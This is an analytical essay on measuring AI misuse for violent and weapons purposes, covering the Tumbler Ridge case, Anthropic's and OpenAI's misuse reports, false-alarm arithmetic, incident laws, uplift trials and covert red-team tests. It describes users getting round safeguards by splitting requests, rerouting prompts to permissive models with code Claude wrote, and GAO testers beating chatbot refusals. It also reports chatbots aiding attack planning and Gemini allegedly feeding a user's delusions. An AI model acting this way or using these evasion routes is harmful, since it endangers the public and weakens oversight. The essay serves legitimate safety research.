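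British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's safety staff recommended contacting the police and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders overruled them (Bot Mutiny, *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal. Teachers and students who survived the attack allege a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

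Outsiders can't easily judge how clear the warning was without reading the conversations. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that, according to the province's attorney general, OpenAI had refused to share them. In September, Mother Jones published what it said were extracts, including tactical advice ChatGPT gave through the second account. *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources and that OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment. If the extracts are genuine, the most alarming evidence was in the account that the company had failed to notice.

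A call to the police might not have prevented the shooting, because they already knew enough to be worried and it is unclear what they would have done with another report. They had gone to the shooter's home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point they had taken guns from the house and later returned them, though she used other guns in the attack. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily. An extremism analyst told The Tyee (2026) that she had an account on a site that features violent videos and had described herself as "addicted" to them. As with Aum, several people each had some of the relevant information.

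In its letter, OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. O'Leary also wrote that the company had made its criteria for referring users to the police more flexible, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI refers them. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

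How far that assurance can be trusted depends on when the company wrote the criteria. If it wrote them before the shooting, the case is a fair test that the criteria passed. If it adjusted them afterwards with this case in mind, they were bound to cover it and might still miss the next one. O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer.

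In October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown of the referrals, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that it gave no baseline. The number can't show whether more users are planning violence, because the company had loosened its criteria for referrals. It also doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous.

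### Other attackers who used chatbots

Investigators have found chatbot conversations after several other attacks. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives and avoiding the police. The man accused of killing two people at Florida State University that April had asked it when the student union would be busiest. In Finland, a boy who stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025 had made hundreds of chatbot queries over nearly four months.

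OpenAI has said that in the Las Vegas and Florida cases, ChatGPT gave information that was already public. That may be true of the answers, but the users' questions could still have been a useful warning. Nobody outside the company knows whether its system flagged them. Bond (2026), in *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT*, reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI had flagged the Florida account before the shooting. If the system missed the account, the detector failed, but if it flagged the account and nobody acted, as at Tumbler Ridge, a better detector would not have helped.

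One possible near miss came to light only through a lawsuit. A man's family alleges that Google's Gemini fed his delusions and sent him, armed, to a place near Miami International Airport, and that he came close to carrying out a mass-casualty attack there. He later killed himself. Google responded that its safeguards generally perform well but that AI models are not perfect. If he had gone home and recovered, the public would probably never have heard about the incident.

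All these attacks used guns, knives or explosives, so they are weak evidence about whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. They are better evidence about safeguards, because a company faces many of the same tasks when a user may be planning a biological attack. It must notice the conversation, judge whether the person is serious, decide whether to call the police, and keep the person from returning under another name. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the company noticed the conversation but did not keep the person from returning.

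Some users are much harder for AI companies to monitor. Mother Jones reports that the terms of corporate plans largely keep the companies from looking at customers' conversations, and that more than nine million people use ChatGPT through such plans. An insider with legitimate access to pathogens, like the man the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, could well have such an account through an employer.

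### Selecting cases by their outcome

Warning signs look clearer once people know what happened. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told how it ended rated that ending as more likely than people who weren't told, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know. Someone who reads now about foul-smelling mist on a Tokyo street knows about the later subway attack, which the officers who sampled the mist did not.

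Hindsight is less of a problem in the Tumbler Ridge case than in most, because OpenAI's staff were alarmed about the user in June 2025, before the shooting. But the public knows about their debate over that user only because of the shooting. They may have had the same debate about many other users who never hurt anyone.

Even without hindsight, which affects how people read a sign, choosing cases by their outcome causes an error because it leaves out everyone who showed the same sign and did nothing. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users, roughly the number Mother Jones gives for ChatGPT. In this example, where the other numbers are invented, ten users will carry out an attack, and eight of them have alarming conversations first. Another 7,992 users have such conversations but will never attack anyone. Only one in 1,000 of the people who show the sign will attack, but a researcher who studies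 only the attackers will find it in 80 percent of them and may conclude that it is an excellent predictor.

The sign is still very informative, because it raises the chance that a user will attack from one in 80 million to one in 1,000. Whether the company should report all 8,000 people depends on how much a report would harm them and what the police can do with it. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms", and that police have often failed to react properly to the reports they get. Brief visits from a trained team would be well worth it to prevent eight attacks, but 8,000 armed raids would probably do more harm than good.

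Case histories can't show what share of people with a given warning sign go on to attack, however many of them researchers collect. Researchers would have to start with everyone who showed the sign and find out what became of them. The Canadian government asked for something close to this in March 2026. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reported that the AI minister wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and consider whether to refer it to the police. If the police then recorded what they found, they could estimate what share of flagged users had a weapon, a target or a history of violence. A similar review of users flagged for biological weapons would be unlikely to find an attacker, but it could show how many had a laboratory or had tried to buy materials.

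## Misuse records from deployed AI systems

People who only thought about making a weapon used to leave almost no trace, which is partly why Carus found so few cases that went no further than interest. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make one leaves a record on a company's servers. AI companies can see an early stage of misuse that the police and earlier researchers mostly could not. The public sees what the companies choose to publish, plus whatever reaches a court or a newspaper.

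### Five biological cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 is the most detailed account so far. As far as the company knew, no private firm had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its products to develop biological weapons. The report describes five biological cases, including the chikungunya grant application. In all five, the users had got around Anthropic's ban on customers in certain countries.

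| Subject of the research | What Anthropic's biology filter did | What the user got from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-of-function work on chikungunya | Blocked the grant application | Later, editing of research outputs |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Confined the work to the weakest models | Mostly clerical help with planning, data and writing |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Let the requests through | A complete grant application in about an hour |
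| Animal venoms | Let most requests through | A catalogue of venom molecules and software for optimising them |
| Redesigned toxins | Let most requests through | Help with design work and progress reports |

A count of blocked requests would have missed the last three cases. Anthropic built the filter to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons, but the venom and toxin researchers were scientists working on new molecules, some of which might become painkillers. The company banned them for evading its regional restrictions. It is unclear whether it would have banned anyone for the same work in a country where Claude is available.

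The bird flu case is probably the most worrying. The virus has killed about half the people with confirmed infections, but doesn't yet spread efficiently between humans. Over several weeks, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on the virus's adaptation to mammals, and the details suggested that the research group had samples of it. Because the filter covered the stronger models, the whole exchange was with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which can't do expert-level biology. The case is good evidence that such research is going on, but weak evidence that AI has sped it up much.

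Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, and it may also have had commercial reasons to be selective. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) noted that the report appeared while the company was planning to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may want to seem alert to misuse but not overwhelmed by it.

A separate search gives a better idea of what is typical, because it started from users' affiliations instead of alarming requests and so turned up harmless work too. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. If Anthropic repeated the search in the same way and published how many efforts fell into each group, readers could see a trend among these institutions, but they would learn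 nothing about attackers working alone.

### What the scientists intended

Anthropic concludes from the cases that researchers tied to states of concern routinely evade its controls to do dual-use work, often knowing it is dual-use. It does not take the cases as evidence that biological attacks using Claude are imminent.

Two experts who read the report before publication considered its findings more worrying, according to Volz. Andrew Weber, who oversaw US defences against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under President Obama, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings were real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build dangerous pathogens.

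The published facts don't establish that. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check either interpretation. Besides the five cases, Weber relied on his view that Russia, China and North Korea still develop biological weapons. Anyone who shares that view has reason to be more suspicious of virology at a military institute, though armies also study viruses to protect their own troops.

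Asking scientists about their work might not show whether it is misuse. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A database that sorted users by their own intentions would have classified most of them as harmless.

Another case in the report supports Anthropic's view that open malice is often a sign of low sophistication. An Iranian operator building tools to spy on people inside Iran sent Claude some plainly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine out of ten of them. The safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the job into small pieces across several sessions. A log of refusals would therefore include many of the operator's clumsiest requests but omit most of the ones that helped.

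### Six conventional-weapons cases

The users in the conventional-weapons cases were often much closer to a working product. Three of the six cases were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. One Chinese user drafted the specification for a system to intercept torpedoes. Another wrote software for planning attacks on air defences and changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. A third gathered public information on microwave weapons and their suppliers. One of the Russian cases was the procurement manager in Moscow. In the other, a small freelance team was building a swarm of attack drones and had loaded some of its code onto circuit boards.

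The group in Yemen had three weapons programmes, including one for a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. It ran several copies of Claude at once in place of a team of software engineers, with one writing code and another reviewing it. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group came back to Claude within hours of a rocket test to work out what had gone wrong, so Anthropic thinks the test failed.

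This might count as a near miss, but what it shows about the safeguards depends on why the rocket failed. If the guidance software was faulty because Claude had refused to help with part of it, a safeguard worked. But if a weld gave way, the safeguards had nothing to do with the failure, and the next rocket may fly. Engineers can take apart a pump that fails at a nuclear plant, but Anthropic had no access to the rocket, and banning the group's accounts also cut off most of what the company could learn about the programme.

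All of these users had some expertise and access to hardware or institutions, so their cases are weak evidence about whether AI can turn a beginner into a weapons maker. But they show that capable groups will use a commercial chatbot for weapons work even though the company might be watching. That weakens the argument that only amateurs will appear in company records, although a group that kept all its work on private computers would not appear in them.

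### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's misuse reports from 2026 are mostly about deception. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam run from Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) adds that OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and to a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's later reports focus on covert influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China, one of which blamed data centres for rising electricity prices.

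The results of an influence operation are easier to trace because its posts and articles are public, whereas there is no comparable public record of what became of a user who asked about toxins. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that a campaign built around a supposed Israeli think tank seemed to have reached fairly small audiences. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered another fake research centre, this time in Latin America. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the local staff seemed not to know they were working for Russians, and that they had written much of the published material without AI.

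Much of what the public knows about weapons queries to ChatGPT comes from a July 2026 Wall Street Journal article, which Pearl (2026) summarises in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. The Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked how to make poisons and biological weapons, and that experts who reviewed the exchanges judged some answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI told the Journal that most queries were about poisons. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the company banned the users but did not notify the authorities, and the law did not require it to do so.

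The figure of "hundreds" of queries is too vague to give a rate. Pearl dates the queries to the summer of 2025, but The Decoder dates them to the period since that summer, so the figure may cover three months or a year. It also combines people who wanted to poison a relative with people who wanted to start an epidemic. The first group is probably much larger, judging by Carus's historical cases.

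OpenAI is far more exact about child exploitation than about weapons queries. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases between January and June 2026. Companies can count these reports because they all go to one organisation with an established procedure for receiving them, and there is no equivalent organisation or procedure for weapons queries.

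OpenAI's referrals to the police show how much a count can depend on policy. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, also summarising the Journal, gives the usual number as 15 to 30 a year, or about four to eight a quarter. Rijo reported more than 200 for the third quarter of 2026, which is at least 27 times as many. OpenAI had loosened its criteria, so the rise is very unlikely to reflect an equal increase in the danger its users posed. The old figure also partly reflected an internal disagreement, in which staff reportedly pushed for more referrals while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

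OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The report would be much more useful for tracking danger if it gave the number of conversations screened and the date of every change to the screening criteria. It could also give the share of flagged users who still seemed dangerous after a person read their conversations.

### Why most flags are false alarms

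The total number of flagged conversations would be a poor measure of danger even if a company never changed its filter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million conversations are malicious. If the filter catches 95 percent of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, it will flag 95 malicious conversations and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 1,050 will be correct.

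The total also barely responds to a change in the danger, as these rounded figures show.

| Situation | Correct flags | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95 | 100,000 | 100,095 |
| Twice as many malicious conversations | 190 | 100,000 | 100,190 |
| False-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.11% | 95 | 110,000 | 110,095 |
| False-alarm rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01% | 95 | 10,000 | 10,095 |

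Doubling the number of malicious conversations raises the total number of flags by less than 0.1 percent. A tiny increase in the false-alarm rate, which a new biology course or a popular film about a plague could cause, raises it by 10 percent. Catching every malicious conversation would add only five correct flags, so reducing false alarms would do far more to make the total informative.

A flag is still a useful reason to look more closely. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, human reviewers work alongside automated systems, and the company may investigate a user further and notify the police in egregious cases. If each review takes five minutes, 100,095 flags would take about 8,300 hours, which five people could complete in a year. If the 100 million conversations all took place in one day, the company would need more than a thousand reviewers.

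Companies can also look for patterns across a user's conversations. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes OpenAI's finding that someone would need weeks or months of sustained help from an AI system to make a biological weapon. A long series of odd questions is therefore much more worrying than a single one.

Suppose, for example, that the 100 million conversations come from five million users with 20 each. Five of the users are plotters, and all 20 of their conversations are malicious. The company investigates anyone with at least three flags. If false alarms occur at random, an innocent user has about a one in 900,000 chance of reaching three. The company would investigate about 11 people, including the five plotters.

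False alarms aren't random, though. A virologist may set off a biology filter every day. In the worst case, all 100,000 false alarms come from 5,000 scientists whose every conversation triggers the filter. The same rule would then pick out 5,005 people, only five of them plotters, which is hardly better than looking at single conversations. The real result would fall between this case and the one where false alarms are random. To tell the scientists from the plotters, the company would need other information, such as proof of where someone works. This is one reason Anthropic wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. Vetting would remove many false alarms, but it would not stop a trusted insider.

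An account also doesn't always correspond to one person. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who sent tens of thousands of messages within days. Conversely, Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian drone team, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance work. An AI developer that judges each account by its own history could therefore blame a reseller's innocent customers for one person's questions, or miss a plotter who spreads questions over several accounts.

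### Where blocked users go

The chikungunya platform shows how a company's count of refusals can fall while the research continues. A developer rerouted the platform's biology prompts to more permissive models after testing the change with prompts that Claude would normally refuse. The test failed if any of these prompts reached Claude. Once it passed, the platform's most worrying questions should no longer have appeared among Claude's refusals. Anthropic later found that the research had continued to advance.

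Claude wrote much of the code for this change. The developer had described the task as a way to deal with unnecessary refusals, a common complaint among honest users, so the step that removed the warning signs from the record would have looked like routine software work.

Some users, like the bird flu researcher, move to a weaker model from the same company. This is at least a partial success for the safeguards, because the weaker model gave less help. Others open new accounts. After Anthropic blocked nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba had been using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved to a second set. The Tumbler Ridge shooter also opened a second ChatGPT account.

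A user may also supplement or replace Claude with a private model. The Chinese user who wrote the air-defence software ran one on an internal network alongside Claude. Pearl notes that people can modify downloadable models to stop them refusing requests. A company that trains its own model on Claude's answers copies some of Claude's abilities but not its safeguards. In Anthropic's research, models trained this way could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied answers contained little about those subjects. A blocked user might therefore get nearly the same help a year later from a model that nobody monitors.

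A company's records can even include requests from people who thought they had stopped using its models. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic over ten days, mostly to Claude's Opus models, while the customers thought they were using Kimi. A customer who had switched from Claude to avoid its filters could still have had a request sent to Claude, but under one of Moonshot's fraudulent accounts.

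The chikungunya platform used a zero-data-retention service, which means the AI provider doesn't keep the text of conversations. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but an investigator who learns of a new warning sign can't search past conversations to count how often it appeared. Anthropic argues that providers need to keep at least some data to identify misuse. Doing so would improve the record but reduce privacy.

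Blocking can still help when banned users move to another model, since moving takes time and the replacement may be worse. But a company can learn more about the effect of its bans by following some of the people it has banned, as Anthropic did with the chikungunya platform, than by counting blocked requests.

### The contrast with software flaws

Security researchers have much better records of software flaws. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in November 2026 that the number of vulnerabilities recorded that year had already passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, which has made flaws easier to find. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

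The share of flaws that attackers exploit is a kind of conversion probability that researchers can observe. At 1.4 percent, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with no more than about 700 the year before. The share held steady, so the number of exploited flaws probably about doubled too. The share should have fallen if AI had mainly been finding obscure flaws that no attacker cared about, so it would have been wrong to dismiss the surge as better detection.

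The share for 2026 may rise because attackers have had little time to exploit flaws recorded in the autumn. An exploited flaw can also be a minor nuisance, so 1.4 percent is not the chance that a flaw leads to a disaster.

Researchers can estimate what share of known software flaws attackers have used. Flaws have public identification numbers, so different firms can count the same flaw once, and attacks often leave traces on victims' computers that show which flaws the attackers used. Almost nothing comparable exists for weapons queries. If the number of flagged weapons queries doubled next year, no one would know what share had led to a serious attempt in either year.

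### Which events count as incidents

Public databases and laws could fill some of the gaps in company reports, but many of them leave out near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the main definitions of an AI incident in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The AI Incident Database has one of the broadest, which includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The OECD's definition requires that an AI system has led to harm, such as an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights.

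The laws are narrower still, since they cover only serious events.

| Law or database | Does it cover near misses? | Time limit for companies to report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes | None, since reports are voluntary |
| OECD definition | No | None |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | No | 2 days for major infrastructure disruption, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Only some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

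California's law lists four types of incident. Three require harm, for example when the theft of a model leads to a death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and thereby makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even if nobody is hurt. New York's RAISE Act adopted the same definition. An earlier version of the act had tied incidents to critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

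The exception for deception is sensible, but it covers models that deceive their developers, so it would not apply to a person who tries and fails to get a model's help with a pathogen. Under these definitions, neither California nor the EU seems to require Anthropic to report its five biological cases, because no one is known to have been harmed. The public learned about them because the company chose to publish them.

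The AI Incident Database's broad definition of an incident doesn't solve this problem, because the database depends on people submitting reports, and usually only the company knows about a blocked query. The database also encourages submissions with a leaderboard, which is a good way to collect more cases but means that a few enthusiastic contributors could cause a rise in the total.

Incident monitors can also apply their definitions loosely. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) is the entry for the ChatGPT queries in the organisation's incident monitor. An AI-generated explanation classes the event as an "incident" rather than a "hazard" because users could potentially carry out harmful acts with the answers. The entry names nobody who was hurt, so the event would seem to be a hazard under the OECD's own definition. If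 an automated system applies the rule this loosely, a researcher who counts incidents to measure actual harm will unknowingly include some near misses.

Sidhu and colleagues found that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, unlike other high-risk fields such as aviation, which collects confidential reports as part of its safety work. They also ask how to count a failure that recurs. Suppose a faulty filter lets the same dangerous answer through to 500 people. Someone repairing safeguards should count one failure, while someone estimating how many people gained dangerous knowledge should count 500, so a useful record would include both numbers.

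Automated monitoring will not find all misuse. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Customers notice when a service breaks and report it. But when a chatbot helps a poisoner, the only person who knows is the poisoner, who has no reason to report it. Human reports are therefore likely to catch less of what monitoring misses.

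### A proposal for reporting near misses

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes defining incidents in terms of a "national security case" that a company would write before releasing an advanced model. The case would be a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk to national security, broken down into specific claims with evidence for each. For instance, the company might claim that the model can't help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert to find and exploit software flaws. An incident would be any event that weakens one of these claims, whether or not it causes harm.

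The company would have to report an incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause with extensive access to the model, and require all relevant AI companies to fix the weakness. Ortega modelled these steps on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which count near misses or early signs of harm as incidents.

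This approach is attractive for misuse mainly because nobody has to settle what the user intended. If Anthropic had claimed that its bans keep people out, it would have had to report an incident when the chikungunya platform's operator returned within days, whether the virologists were developing a vaccine or a weapon.

Much would depend on how companies wrote their claims. A promise that a filter stops 95 percent of a defined set of dangerous requests is easy to test, and new evidence can clearly weaken it. Hardly any evidence could weaken a claim that safeguards are "robust", so companies would have an incentive to be vague unless the agency insisted on claims it could measure. The definition also has no minimum size. Users find small ways around safeguards all the time, so the agency could receive more reports than it could handle unless it set a threshold. Setting one would bring back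 the problem of judging in advance which small failures could lead to a large one.

If the agency could make every company fix the same weakness, people blocked by one service would have fewer alternatives, which could reduce displacement. This power would not affect models that people already run on their own computers, or foreign companies that ignore the agency.

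## Controlled trials and expert forecasts of AI-assisted attacks

When an AI company discovers that its filter missed a dangerous answer, it still doesn't know whether the user could have acted on it. Researchers can study this by giving people a task, letting a random half use AI, and comparing the results. These trials measure uplift, which affects one factor in the conversion formula. Other researchers have tested whether chatbots stop a would-be attacker, or have asked experts to estimate the risk of catastrophe.

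### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers.

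Participants had eight weeks to work on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus not known to cause disease. Staff provided a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference was far from statistically significant. The data are compatible with AI doing anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

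So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The result is good evidence that AI didn't have a huge effect on these beginners, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

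Some secondary results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and significant. But this was one of many comparisons, so chance could have produced it.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These leads are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a small early lead can carry through to later steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

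### What a newer model might change

The trial measured whether beginners who already have a laboratory and the right materials can do the work. It did not test getting the materials, setting up a laboratory or combining the steps into one project. It also had no skilled participants, whereas the people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists. One of the trial's researchers, writing for the evaluation organisation METR, argued that studies of expert teams are essential but will be harder to run, partly because success at novel research is harder to define. METR (2026) also notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial.

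Newer models matter because bad advice caused some of the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task, which begins with a choice that a person can make entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people had chosen correctly but only 12 of them succeeded, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for wrong materials along with the right ones. Judging by what they used in their last attempt, only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41 percent instead of 21 percent.

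Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes behind those failures. If all 60 people who requested materials had followed a workable plan and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly despite poor advice may also have been better in the laboratory. But it shows how a trial's result can go out of date even if beginners' laboratory skills don't improve.

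### Trials without a laboratory

AI helps beginners much more with work that needs only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people from fields such as English and philosophy on written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds on longer tasks that involved programming. Beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

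Hong and colleagues' data are inconsistent with a fourfold improvement in completing the core laboratory tasks. The two trials used different people and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that AI raises test scores far more than success in the laboratory, and that test scores are therefore a poor proxy for that success.

A small planning trial from November 2026 had a different weakness. The AI company Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with Kimi K3 (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and did no laboratory work. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi.

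Both groups used AI, because the company wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from existing models. Without a group that worked without AI, the trial can't show how much either model helps, and three scores above zero are too few to show much about the difference between them. The median score of zero in both groups isn't very reassuring, since the danger would come from the one or two people in ten who did better.

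### Investigators posing as attackers

Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers, so their trial can't show how well safeguards work. Covert tests can show this, at least for the testers. In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, and CNN tested ten chatbots with scenarios such as school shootings and bombings. The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) reports that the testers posed as 13-year-old boys and that eight chatbots assisted them in more than half of their responses. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Snapchat's My AI and Claude refused most of the time, and that only Claude reliably discouraged the user. Gizmodo called the findings eyebrow-raising but limited in scope and statistical rigour.

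In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Investigators randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that safeguards were triggered in every test, for example by refusing a request or suspending the account, but the investigators got around them each time and had what they judged to be a workable plan in less than 12 hours.

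Claude did well in one of these tests and failed the other. Persistence probably explains much of the difference, because GAO's investigators used common techniques for getting past safeguards, though the models may also have changed between the tests. A refusal rate therefore depends on how hard the tester tries as well as on the chatbot. A company that reports one should say what kind of user its test was meant to represent.

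GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but wrote that the chatbots had assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. A control group doing the same task with only a search engine would have made that claim more convincing, because GAO could then have measured how much time the chatbots saved.

Covert tests measure whether a safeguard stops a request, not how many real attackers make such requests or how many would succeed. The tests also ended with a plan, and many people who have a plan for an attack never carry it out.

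Such tests could be more useful for estimating the detection rate, because investigators know how many attacks they pretended to plan. A company could check how many of the testers' accounts its system flagged, and how many of those flags a human reviewer took seriously. If it noticed six out of ten, it could directly estimate its detection rate at 60%, though only for attackers who behave like the testers.

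### Forecasts of an epidemic

An attacker with a plan or a laboratory skill must still complete several more steps to cause mass death, and researchers have mostly relied on expert judgment to assess those steps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then re-estimated it under various hypothetical situations.

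| Assumed situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No particular assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The estimates are not precise enough to support fine comparisons. A model that helps half of all non-experts make a live virus seems much more dangerous than one that gets a high test score, yet the median estimate for it was slightly lower. Forecasters may have had a reason, for example that they expected a model with that score to help skilled scientists too, but the difference could easily be noise.

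Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecasts would then imply a yearly risk of 1.5 percent. But o3 was among the models in Hong and colleagues' trial, where AI had no clear effect on whether beginners completed the core tasks. The experts may have been right that a model able to help people build viruses would be dangerous, but wrong to assume that a model with that test score could do so.

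The safeguards in the last row are protection against users who try to get around a model's restrictions, and a legal requirement for DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts expected these to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. GAO's success in getting around models' restrictions with common techniques is a reason to doubt the forecast for the first safeguard. But it is only a limited reason, because GAO's tests involved plans for bombings and grid attacks, and companies may guard biology more closely.

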